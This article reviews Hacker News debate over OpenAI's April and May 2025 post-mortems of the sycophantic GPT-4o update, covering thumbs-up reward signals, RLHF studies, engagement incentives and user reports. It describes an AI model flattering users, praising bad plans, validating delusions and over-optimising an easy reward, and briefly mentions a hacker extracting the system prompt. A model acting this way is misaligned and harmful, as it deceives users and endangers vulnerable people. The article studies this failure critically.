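# Hacker News on OpenAI's two post-mortems of the GPT-4o sycophancy update (2025)

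## What did OpenAI say went wrong, and where did Hacker News discuss it?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they proposed. This behavior is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025; the April post) is a short notice that gives one cause and promises fixes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025; the May post) is several times longer and describes how the company trains and tests its updates.

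Readers of Hacker News (HN), a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued at length over the April post. Most HN readers work in software. They gave opinions on what OpenAI rewards in training, why it wants an agreeable chatbot and whether anyone had tried the update before launch. OpenAI had disclosed very little about any of this by then. The May post disclosed more, so it can be used to check some of their guesses.

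### Five days in April

According to the May post, OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI published the April post on Tuesday.

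OpenAI's May post shows that the Sunday-night edit to the system prompt was a stopgap to limit the damage while the company replaced the model, but some people on HN took it for the whole repair. Outsiders had obtained what looked like the system prompt; Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing it. Simon Willison, a blogger who comments on HN as simonw, had compared an old version with a new one. An instruction to "match the user's vibe" had been replaced with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A commenter called myfonj wrongly thought that the fix was most probably little more than this swap. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, noted that OpenAI had not confirmed removing the line about vibes, but he chose to believe it had because the company had not denied it. The May post does not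 quote the prompt either.

The best-known example of the behaviour came from Reddit, where a user asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". According to the post's title, ChatGPT called the idea genius and told the user to invest $30,000 in it. In the reply that Willison reproduced, ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and praised the product names.

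Willison also posted the example on HN, where a commenter called clysm dismissed it as a fake because the prompt and the reply were in the same style. Willison answered that the similarity was a reason to believe it, since the system prompt had told the model to copy the user's tone. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't authenticate the screenshot. Another commenter pointed out that the model more or less conceded the idea was poor in the market analysis further down its full reply. A third found that even in a milder answer to the plan, the model took the product's appeal for granted. The example is probably genuine but certainly extreme, and a typical user would have seen something blander. The May post is more useful for judging how far the problem went. In it, OpenAI admits that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and links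 this to mental health risks.

The flattery began before 24 April. The commenter im3w1l had complained about it roughly a month earlier and suspected an early test version. Another commenter, joshstrange, had long been irritated that voice mode greeted ordinary follow-up questions with "Great question!" Both reports are hard to verify, but they fit the wording of the May post. OpenAI wrote there that the update made the model "noticeably more" sycophantic and that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

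### The April post

In its first post-mortem, OpenAI gave a one-sentence diagnosis. When adjusting the model's default personality, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI mentioned that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but didn't say whether anything about that had changed. Its remedies were revised training and system prompts, more evaluations, more user testing before release, and feedback weighted towards long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised a choice of default personalities because, it said, no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

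Offering a choice of personalities addresses the complaint that ChatGPT's manner annoys some people, but it does much less for a user whose bad plan the model has just praised. That user may well prefer the personality that praised it.

Willison called the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all about what was essentially a bug in a chatbot's personality. On HN, a commenter called flakiness had hoped to learn how OpenAI trained the model and whether the fault lay in the training data or in a separate model of people's preferences, but found neither in the post.

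### How OpenAI trains an update

According to OpenAI's May 2025 post, the company had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it there in May 2024. Each involved a new round of post-training, a two-stage process that starts from a pre-trained base model. The base model has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text, but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

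In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The second step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this many times moves the model towards whatever scores well. When the scores come from people's judgements, either directly or through a second model trained to predict them, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, an abbreviation that HN commenters use often.

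OpenAI uses several scores at once and calls each one a reward signal. The signals are meant to capture, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. OpenAI gives the signals different weights, which matter as much as the signals themselves.

A toy case shows why. Suppose there are only two signals, one for correctness and one for users' liking, and the total is their weighted sum. A frank reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for liking, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. (The numbers are invented; OpenAI has given neither its weights nor its formula in the May post.) With 80 per cent of the weight on correctness, the frank reply wins:

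- frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

Cut the weight on correctness to 40 per cent and the order flips, though neither reply has changed:

- frank: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50
- flattering: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70

Training on the second set of weights would push the model towards flattery even if nobody at the company had asked for it.

### What the May post added

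In its fuller diagnosis, OpenAI said the April update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. One change added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment. It was even more tentative about memory, saying it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

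The post also describes four kinds of check that OpenAI runs before releasing an update. Offline evaluations test the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In what the company informally calls vibe checks, experienced staff use the model and judge how it behaves. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mainly covered harm by malicious users, with some tests on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, in A/B tests, OpenAI gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. None of the four checks specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update although some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off.

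The gap is odd because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune before the rollback that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI conceded the point more mildly in its May post, writing that stating goals is not enough without strong evaluations to back them.

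The second post shifted the fault from the model's personality to the company's procedures, and most of its promises were about procedure too. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also admitted that it had not prioritised people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown over the previous year.

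Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with OpenAI's post and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the frank report engineers write after a service fails. The comparison fits the timeline and the account of the launch decision. It fits the explanation of the cause less well, because engineers who blame a change for an outage can usually remove that change alone and show that the fault goes away. OpenAI removed the whole update at once and reported no test of its parts in the post.

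### The Hacker News threads

The main HN discussion of the April post (the first thread) had 557 points in a copy stored in February 2026 by frontpage, a site that republishes HN. An early automated digest of HN counted 101 comments, and the stored copy has many more. Searches for the May post by title find no HN discussion of it (the second thread), so the size, date and comments of any such thread are unknown. A third HN discussion was about an essay that Sean Goedecke published the day before the April post. Commenters there debated whether sycophancy is a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates its users.

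The top comment in the first thread was a joke by a user called whatnow37373, who congratulated OpenAI in the voice of its own withdrawn model: "Wow - What an excellent update!" The user wrote that fixing the problem "takes real courage and commitment" and offered to write a plan for the next update, and the code too. Willison told his readers not to miss it and called it "savage".

Some readers didn't see at first that the comment was satire. Nuzzerino was about to attack the writer before realising that it "had to be satire", and hansmayer admitted taking the writer for "another fanboy". The automated digest summarised the comment as praise for OpenAI's "commendable commitment to addressing core issues". A sentiment analysis of the thread could also count its most prominent piece of mockery as support for the April post.

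Counting by hand would not help much. HN shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it, so a reader cannot tell a popular view from an ignored one. The 557 points are for the link, which people upvote because they find it interesting, whether they admire OpenAI or are furious with it. The number of comments is also a poor guide, because threads go off topic and a few people post a great deal. Replies to the parody move on to whether anybody uses Grok, the rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and whether a long dash shows that a machine wrote the text. Two users, thethethethe and voidspark, account for much of the argument about ChatGPT and psychosis.

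The people who comment also differ from the people who use ChatGPT. The commenter thinkingemote described HN's readers as "early adopters and techies" and contrasted them with the average person OpenAI needs to win over. Several commenters rarely saw the default personality. minimaxir avoids the ChatGPT website and uses models through the API, where developers write their own system prompt, and scarface_74 noticed no difference after the update because of a custom instruction demanding criticism. MichaelAza, who had asked for a dry and slightly cynical ChatGPT, liked the withdrawn version, which followed that request better than the previous version had. These comments therefore cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users, or even of HN's, held a given opinion.

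Individual comments can still be valuable when they link to something others can open. For example, thethethethe and voidspark argued over a Reddit screenshot in which a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening. voidspark called the example bullshit and linked to a shared transcript in which ChatGPT repeatedly tells the user to stop and call emergency services. thethethethe quoted the opening of the same transcript, where the model calls hearing what seems to be the voice of God "a really powerful and important moment" and only gently suggests staying grounded. Both quotations are accurate, and they show that the model encouraged the user first and warned them later. thethethethe also said that ChatGPT was feeding an acquaintance's delusions at that moment. That report may well be true, and it is more alarming than the transcript, but nobody else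 in the thread could check it.

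## Did training on thumbs-up ratings cause the flattery?

Training on the ratings was probably part of the cause. In the May post, OpenAI listed a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among several changes that together made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but did not say how much the ratings contributed. Commenters in the first thread relied on the April post, which offered little explanation beyond a remark about short-term feedback. Some blamed the ratings, and some blamed all training on human preferences. Others suspected the system prompt or thought the model had become too good at following users' personality settings.

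### Ratings as a target

In frontpage's copy of the thread, the commenter andyferris was alarmed that OpenAI trained models directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and compared this to Facebook tuning its feed for engagement. andyferris wanted people to study trends in the ratings instead, to find weak areas and direct research there. An analyst who saw approval jump could recognise that flattery was the reason, whereas a reinforcement learning system would only receive a higher score.

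The commenter kmacdough cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An answer that earns a thumbs-up has usually helped, so the ratings are a reasonable guide to quality until a model is trained on them. Training then rewards anything that earns a thumbs-up, including praise that helps nobody. kmacdough thought there were a thousand ways to raise the ratings, only a few of which would benefit users.

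The law applies less obviously to the thumbs-down. In May, OpenAI defended the new signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in RLHF, similarly wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that he could easily see why a frustrated user clicks thumbs-down but had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

Another commenter, mvkel, was reminded of the Pepsi Challenge, a marketing campaign built on blind tastings of Pepsi and Coca-Cola. People tend to prefer the sweeter drink in a sip and the less sweet one over a whole can. A thumbs rating is like the sip because it applies to a single reply. SeanAnderson reported liking the update at first, but after longer use found its wit placating and trusted the model far less. That is one person's experience, though it matches OpenAI's admission in April that it had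 neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Do people rate flattery more highly?

The ratings theory only works if people reward flattery when they rate single conversations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to be sycophantic or not.

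Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. On the seven-point scale, the estimated advantage was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.46 in the live chats. But people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

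One experiment also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings. People rated replies higher for saying they were in the right, however the replies were phrased. They often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, and users who mistake flattery for a fair assessment have no reason to click thumbs-down.

The experiments are good evidence that such a preference exists, but the effect may be a different size in ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism. They also asked every participant for a rating, whereas ChatGPT users choose whether to rate a response, and those who do may not be typical of users.

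When oldfrenchfries posted the study on Hacker News in March 2026, the commenter trimbo objected to its use of anonymous Reddit users as a standard of comparison, because friends and employees often hold back hard truths too. trimbo added that models criticise ideas efficiently if asked directly. The objection to the Reddit comparison weakens the paper's finding that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. It barely affects the quality ratings, which compare one AI reply with another.

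### How a new signal can tip the balance

Adding a thumbs signal can weaken the primary signal, which OpenAI said had restrained sycophancy, simply by taking a share of the total weight. Let *w* be that share:

reward = (1 − *w*) × primary + *w* × thumbs

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as is the two-signal formula.) The totals are then:

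- candid: 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

They are equal when *w* is 0.375, and above that the flattering answer wins.

The same arithmetic can produce the situation OpenAI described, in which changes that look fine separately do harm together. With *w* at 0.3, the candid answer still wins by 0.68 to 0.62. A second change, perhaps to the training data, might make the primary signal slightly worse at detecting flattery, so that the flattering answer scores 0.6 on it instead of 0.5. Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer would still win by 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Removing either change would fix the problem, so it would be misleading to call just one of them the cause.

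Lambert also thought OpenAI had probably trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and that this predictor was too easy to over-optimise. Over-optimisation means pushing a model so hard towards high scores that it exploits the scorer's mistakes. When there are several rewards, Lambert argued, reinforcement learning will always increase the simplest one. Praise is presumably simpler to produce than a correct answer to a hard question. This is an informed guess, since OpenAI did not describe the predictor or confirm that it had one.

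Researchers at Meta have published the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users would give a reply from the Meta AI chatbot a heart emoji, which they did for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of Meta's Llama language model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on predicted hearts.

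| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | slightly lower | lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | lower still | lower |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. The most visible difference was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers gave the heart signal too much weight, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This worked because people often use the heart to end a chat warmly. The predictor also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

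This is strong evidence that training on users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner and make it do worse on other goals, because the three versions differed only in that weight. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because a heart is more affectionate than a thumbs-up, and a bubbly tone is less serious than endorsing someone's decision to stop taking medication.

### Was the signal new?

OpenAI's two posts are hard to reconcile on whether training on thumbs ratings was new. In April, OpenAI mentioned the ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, as if this were routine. In May, it wrote that the update had introduced an "additional" reward signal based on them.

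Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Goedecke went further in a note he added to his essay *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* after the May post, writing that OpenAI had not previously used thumbs data from ChatGPT for reinforcement learning.

The word "additional" doesn't establish that, so Willison's more cautious reading is better. OpenAI could have added the new signal to an older one that used the same ratings differently. The April wording could also refer to something outside reinforcement learning, such as choosing well-rated answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

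The flattery was older than the update, so it matters when OpenAI began using thumbs ratings as a reward. Goedecke wrote that people had been making fun of OpenAI's sycophantic models for months. If the company first used the ratings this way in April, they can explain why the flattery suddenly got worse but not where it came from. This is a problem for Goedecke's essay, which had traced the flattery to training that rewards a model for getting users to click thumbs-up. By his later reading, OpenAI had not been training ChatGPT that way before the update.

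Goedecke offered a second explanation, from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. Parakhin recalled that when developers first added memory, they planned to let users see the system's profiles of them. People reacted badly to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles. Parakhin said this was also the reason for the "extreme sycophancy RLHF". If he is right, the flattery was deliberate, but OpenAI's account in May gives little support for this. The company was tentative about memory's role and described the overall result as unintended.

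### Preference training in general

The commenter daemonologist thought sycophancy was a fundamental weakness of training on human preferences, not of thumbs-up ratings in particular, and that the April release was just bad enough for the public to notice. In reply, gwd recalled very early models, perhaps GPT-3, keeping their answers when a user corrected them. hexaga suggested this was because the earliest models, as far as hexaga could recall, had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF.

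o11c didn't accept that the flaw was fundamental. It followed, o11c argued, from a choice to mark down replies along the lines of "you're a dumbass", which people would really prefer to give and receive. roywiggins saw a more practical temptation. A company can adjust how agreeable a model is much more easily than how correct it is. If the model gives in to a mistaken user, the mistake looks like the user's, but if it insists on something false, the company gets the blame.

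Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training should make a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

Here *β* is the strength of the training, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one after the multiplication. In an invented example, a user states a false belief and the model agrees 30 per cent of the time before RLHF. If agreeing scores one point higher than correcting the user, agreement rises to 54 per cent when *β* is 1 and to 76 per cent when *β* is 2. If correcting the user scores one point higher, agreement falls to 14 per cent when *β* is 1.

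So the training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward favours, flattery or not. Its effect also depends on how often the model already shows that behaviour. A model that agrees with the false belief only 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time after the weaker round of training, which took the first model to 54 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

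In the next test, called best-of-*N*, a model wrote *N* responses and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

The reward models in these tests preferred the correction on most prompts, which counts against the strongest version of daemonologist's claim. But they favoured the user's mistake on a third of prompts, which is still a serious defect and could easily account for flattery before April. The tests used factual questions and public reward models, so they do not show how often OpenAI's own signals favoured agreement.

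They also narrow roywiggins's point. A developer can reward correctness in mathematics or programming, where a proof checker or a software test can verify an answer. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether someone should leave their partner, so there is much less to check a reward learned from people's judgements against.

Thumbs ratings may also be a particularly risky kind of preference data because ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts. A user with a mistaken belief may reward a reply that shares it, while an independent rater would be less likely to have the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman making much the same suggestion and calling the question "understudied". If they are right, ordinary preference training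 had already made the model somewhat sycophantic and the users' own ratings made it worse, so daemonologist and andyferris were each describing part of the problem.

### The system prompt and users' own settings

On HN, Willison called the instruction to match the user's tone and vibe the root of the whole issue. myfonj assumed the same in believing that the new wording was the whole fix. kmacdough replied that the edit was a small patch over a much bigger issue, and the May post supported this view by showing that the edit was only a stopgap.

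The old instruction may still have made the flattery worse. OpenAI made the edit to quickly reduce "much of the negative impact", and telling an already agreeable model to mirror an excited user is likely to make it flatter more. But a new instruction can suppress a habit the model acquired in training, so even a successful edit would not show that the old instruction caused the flattery.

Comparing GPT-4o with o3, another OpenAI model, might be a better test. whimsicalism was surprised by the lack of sycophancy in o3. practice9 suggested, as a question, that both models had the same system prompt, but did not compare the prompts. If the prompts were the same, they alone cannot explain the difference.

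MichaelAza, who had liked the update's dry, cynical answers, concluded that the new model was much better at following personality instructions and that everyone else was seeing its slightly sycophantic default. glenstein called this an excess of fidelity to users' cues. The idea is appealing because it would explain why one person found the update refreshing when so many others found it irritating.

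Other users had the opposite experience. WhitneyLand told the model not to give compliments and to check every reply for violations, but its replies still contained compliments, followed by acknowledgments of the mistake. thrdbndndn found that the updated model followed simple formatting instructions poorly. The changes OpenAI listed in May did not include better adherence to personality settings. MichaelAza's experience also fits the ratings theory well enough, since a user who asks for cynicism is likely to give a cynical reply a thumbs-up.

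## Was ChatGPT made agreeable to keep people using it?

OpenAI probably did not set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. But it did want people to keep coming back, and it released the flattering update after a test in which more users returned. The public did not learn of that result until November 2025, so commenters in the first thread, in April, had to argue from how the chatbot behaved and what they knew of OpenAI's business.

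### The gym objection

In frontpage's copy of the thread, dpfu described the model's style as "linguistic design as an engagement device", a way to keep people chatting longer. Besides flattering users, ChatGPT tended to end replies by offering to do something more. The commenter sumitkumar kept accepting these offers to see how far they would go. A request for a simple test app led to a market estimate of $2 billion to $20 billion, an investor pitch, a slide deck and finally the offer of a Keynote file. sumitkumar thought this was more dangerous than Instagram. klabb3 blamed the business model, and thought HN readers were surprised only because an old playbook had come back with a new logo and new buzzwords.

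imgabe didn't see why OpenAI would want longer conversations. ChatGPT showed no advertisements, and its users paid either nothing or a fixed monthly fee, so a longer chat raised OpenAI's costs without raising its income. imgabe compared the company to a gym, which does best out of members who pay every month and never show up. Long chats would make commercial sense only on the API, where customers pay for the amount of text they use.

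In reply, leumon suggested that OpenAI wanted more training data, and piva00 added that no rival would have the same conversations and ratings. cvwright thought the company needed engagement figures to show investors. theodric expected users to become dependent on ChatGPT, run out of free messages and buy a subscription. On advertising, jll29 answered "Not yet", and mentioned reports that a "buy this" button was already in the code, but could not verify them.

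theodric's answer is the best of these because it works with the business OpenAI already had. The gym comparison assumes that people who use ChatGPT a lot stay subscribed for no longer than people who hardly use it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. One customer costs $4 a month to serve and cancels after three months, while another talks far more, costs $10 a month and stays for a year. (The costs and lengths of stay are invented.)

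- light user: (20 − 4) × 3 = $48
- heavy user: (20 − 10) × 12 = $120

Heavy users are worth more despite the extra cost. Advertising is a weaker explanation for an update released in April 2025, because jll29 was describing income that OpenAI might earn later.

OpenAI has since confirmed that it pays attention to whether people return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. A company spokesperson called the aim "healthy engagement" and said that people's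 return shows ChatGPT is useful. imgabe may well have been right that OpenAI had no interest in longer chats for their own sake, but OpenAI did judge itself by whether people came back, unlike a gym that hopes its members will stay at home.

### Satisfaction or retention?

OpenAI promised in the April post to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. esafak welcomed this, saying that the software industry pays too little attention to long-term value because it is harder to estimate. im3w1l was less sure and thought it sounded as if OpenAI was using reinforcement learning on user retention.

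Both satisfied and dependent users usually come back to a product. derektank hoped that subscriptions would protect ChatGPT's users, since Facebook had served its users badly because they were not its customers. krackers replied that OpenAI would still want people to form a long-term bond with the product, to make switching harder, and would do this gradually enough that nobody noticed. krackers has the stronger argument. A monthly fee removes the advertiser, but a subscriber who feels unable to leave pays the same as one whom the product serves well.

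Some evidence links heavy use to poorer wellbeing. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month of daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these outcomes. But the result does show that a company could raise its usage figures without making its users better off.

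im3w1l's specific fear remains unconfirmed. The Times reporters describe the return rate as something OpenAI used to compare finished versions of the model, and don't mention it as a reward signal. The distinction matters less than it seems to, though. Choosing the version with the best return rate is like best-of-*N* selection, with whole models in place of single responses. If OpenAI did that at every update, ChatGPT would gradually move towards whatever brings people back, even if its training never rewarded retention.

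### Is flattery a dark pattern?

In the essay that HN discussed separately, Goedecke defined dark patterns as user interfaces "designed to trick users into doing things they'd prefer not to do". His examples were a subscription that takes a click to start but a phone call to cancel, and "drip pricing", where the quoted price rises as the customer gets closer to paying. He argued that constant praise is also a dark pattern when it makes people spend more time talking to the model.

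He also described how the habit could reinforce itself. ChatGPT convinces someone that they are a genius, and they publish a blog post that readers ignore or criticise. Disappointed, they go back to the chatbot for comfort and become more deluded.

According to Goedecke's summary of the discussion, some commenters objected that a dark pattern must be intentional, whereas sycophancy emerges from training. Goedecke replied that if the unsubscribe button on his own product broke, a customer trying to leave would not care whether he had broken it on purpose. He also thought AI companies produce sycophancy largely on purpose, to keep users and to do well on arena benchmarks, in which people compare anonymous replies and pick the one they prefer.

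The first answer is right about the customer but conflicts with his own definition, since nobody designed the broken button to trick anyone. He would have done better to change the definition. Shi and colleagues (2025) define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive behaviours that undermine users' autonomy, and accept that these may be "intentional or inadvertent". By that definition, the April update was a dark pattern whether or not OpenAI intended it to be. State officials have used the term similarly in a document published by the Iowa Attorney General, which calls sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns.

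Goedecke's second answer is about what happened inside the companies, and he had little evidence for it when he wrote. He was more persuasive about the future. He thought engineers had turned against the April model because its flattery was clumsy, and that the incentive to flatter would remain after the rollback. Kran, a researcher whose team studies dark patterns in chatbots, had a similar worry and told VentureBeat that companies might now do the same thing without the public noticing.

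### Intended, tolerated or unnoticed

The charge that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it can mean that the company wanted ChatGPT to flatter users, or that it accepted the flattery because usage rose. If OpenAI didn't notice the flattery, the charge is wrong.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI released the new version even though its Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found that it continued conversations and validated users too readily.

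That warning also counts against the view that OpenAI wanted the flattery. ahoka wrote that the update was "not a bug, but something someone decided to do". The friendliness was deliberate, since the Model Behavior team had spent years turning a cautious, robotic chatbot into a warm and empathetic one. But that same team thought this version went too far, which makes it hard to argue that the excess was planned. In the first thread, krackers more plausibly suggested that OpenAI had aimed to improve retention but had not wanted the result to be so obvious.

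The evidence is strongest that OpenAI tolerated ChatGPT's agreeableness. Before the release, its engineers built many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when the time came to decide.

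This comes close to confirming what klabb3 and dpfu suspected. But users' preference for the responses also counted in HH's favour, and nobody has said how much daily return rose or how much that influenced the decision. The A/B test also doesn't show that people came back for the flattery. The engineers had been trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory too, and any of these changes could have made it more useful.

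Experiments on flattery itself help with the second problem. In a 2025 version of their study of personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues report that participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Saying this at the end of an experiment doesn't show that they would return every day, but the result makes it likely that flattery contributed to HH's success.

OpenAI continued to tolerate some flattery after the rollback. It went back to a version from late March, called GG inside the company, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG's sycophancy probably explains why im3w1l had complained about flattery a month before the first thread. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, a reason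 unrelated to usage.

The commercial pressure became clearer later in the year. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. These events undermine the idea, implied by the gym comparison, that OpenAI had no commercial reason to care how often people used an agreeable chatbot, though they don't prove what anyone was thinking in April.

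### Reports of harm

Several people in the first thread described someone they knew, or had read about, losing touch with reality. The most insistent was thethethethe, who described an acquaintance in a psychotic break. TZubiri knew of at least three people in "a manic relationship with gpt". Over several weeks, ciguy watched someone post on Facebook that ChatGPT had found five or six rare cognitive traits in them, a combination it said occurred in one in a trillion people. ciguy first thought this was self-promotion, but later came to see it as delusion. jumploops linked to a Reddit user who feared that their partner of seven years was sliding into psychosis.

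These are all anecdotes, and none of the commenters could know what would have happened without the chatbot. The commenter siffin argued that people who are that ill "will find validation anywhere", even in the halo around a street lamp. thethethethe answered that not everyone in psychosis reaches that stage, particularly if they get help, and that a tireless machine which always agrees can make things worse. That seems broadly right, since an illness that began without ChatGPT can still become more dangerous because of it.

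The same disagreement lay behind the argument between thethethethe and voidspark over the shared chat with a user who had stopped taking medication. According to voidspark, ChatGPT's later warnings showed that it had quickly recognized how serious the situation was. But thethethethe argued that nobody in a psychotic break would have sent the user's second message, which asked why ChatGPT had not told them to talk to their doctor first and what had changed in its programming. That is too confident about how ill people behave, but it weakens voidspark's case, because the user had supplied the right answer and made it much easier for the model to find. The chat shows that ChatGPT could intervene, but it is poor evidence that the model would do so for someone who gave it no such help.

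The fullest first-hand account came from a retired man with bipolar disorder who lives alone. He wrote that GPT-4o told him he was a genius whose words the world would one day celebrate. He asked it to stop, but it continued, and he considered moving to Google's Gemini to escape the cycle. At worst, he spent 12 hours a day with it. He said the change began when the memory feature arrived, though he wondered whether he had also begun writing his prompts to get more praise.

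He then asked the model why it was so addictive. Its reply described him as a retired man who lived alone and got no praise for his ideas, and concluded that "praise and recognition will maximize his engagement". A language model has no record of why its developers trained it as they did, but it can produce a plausible explanation from text about social media in its training data and from what the user has told it about himself. His account is good evidence of what the chats were like for him, but it provides almost no evidence of OpenAI's motives.

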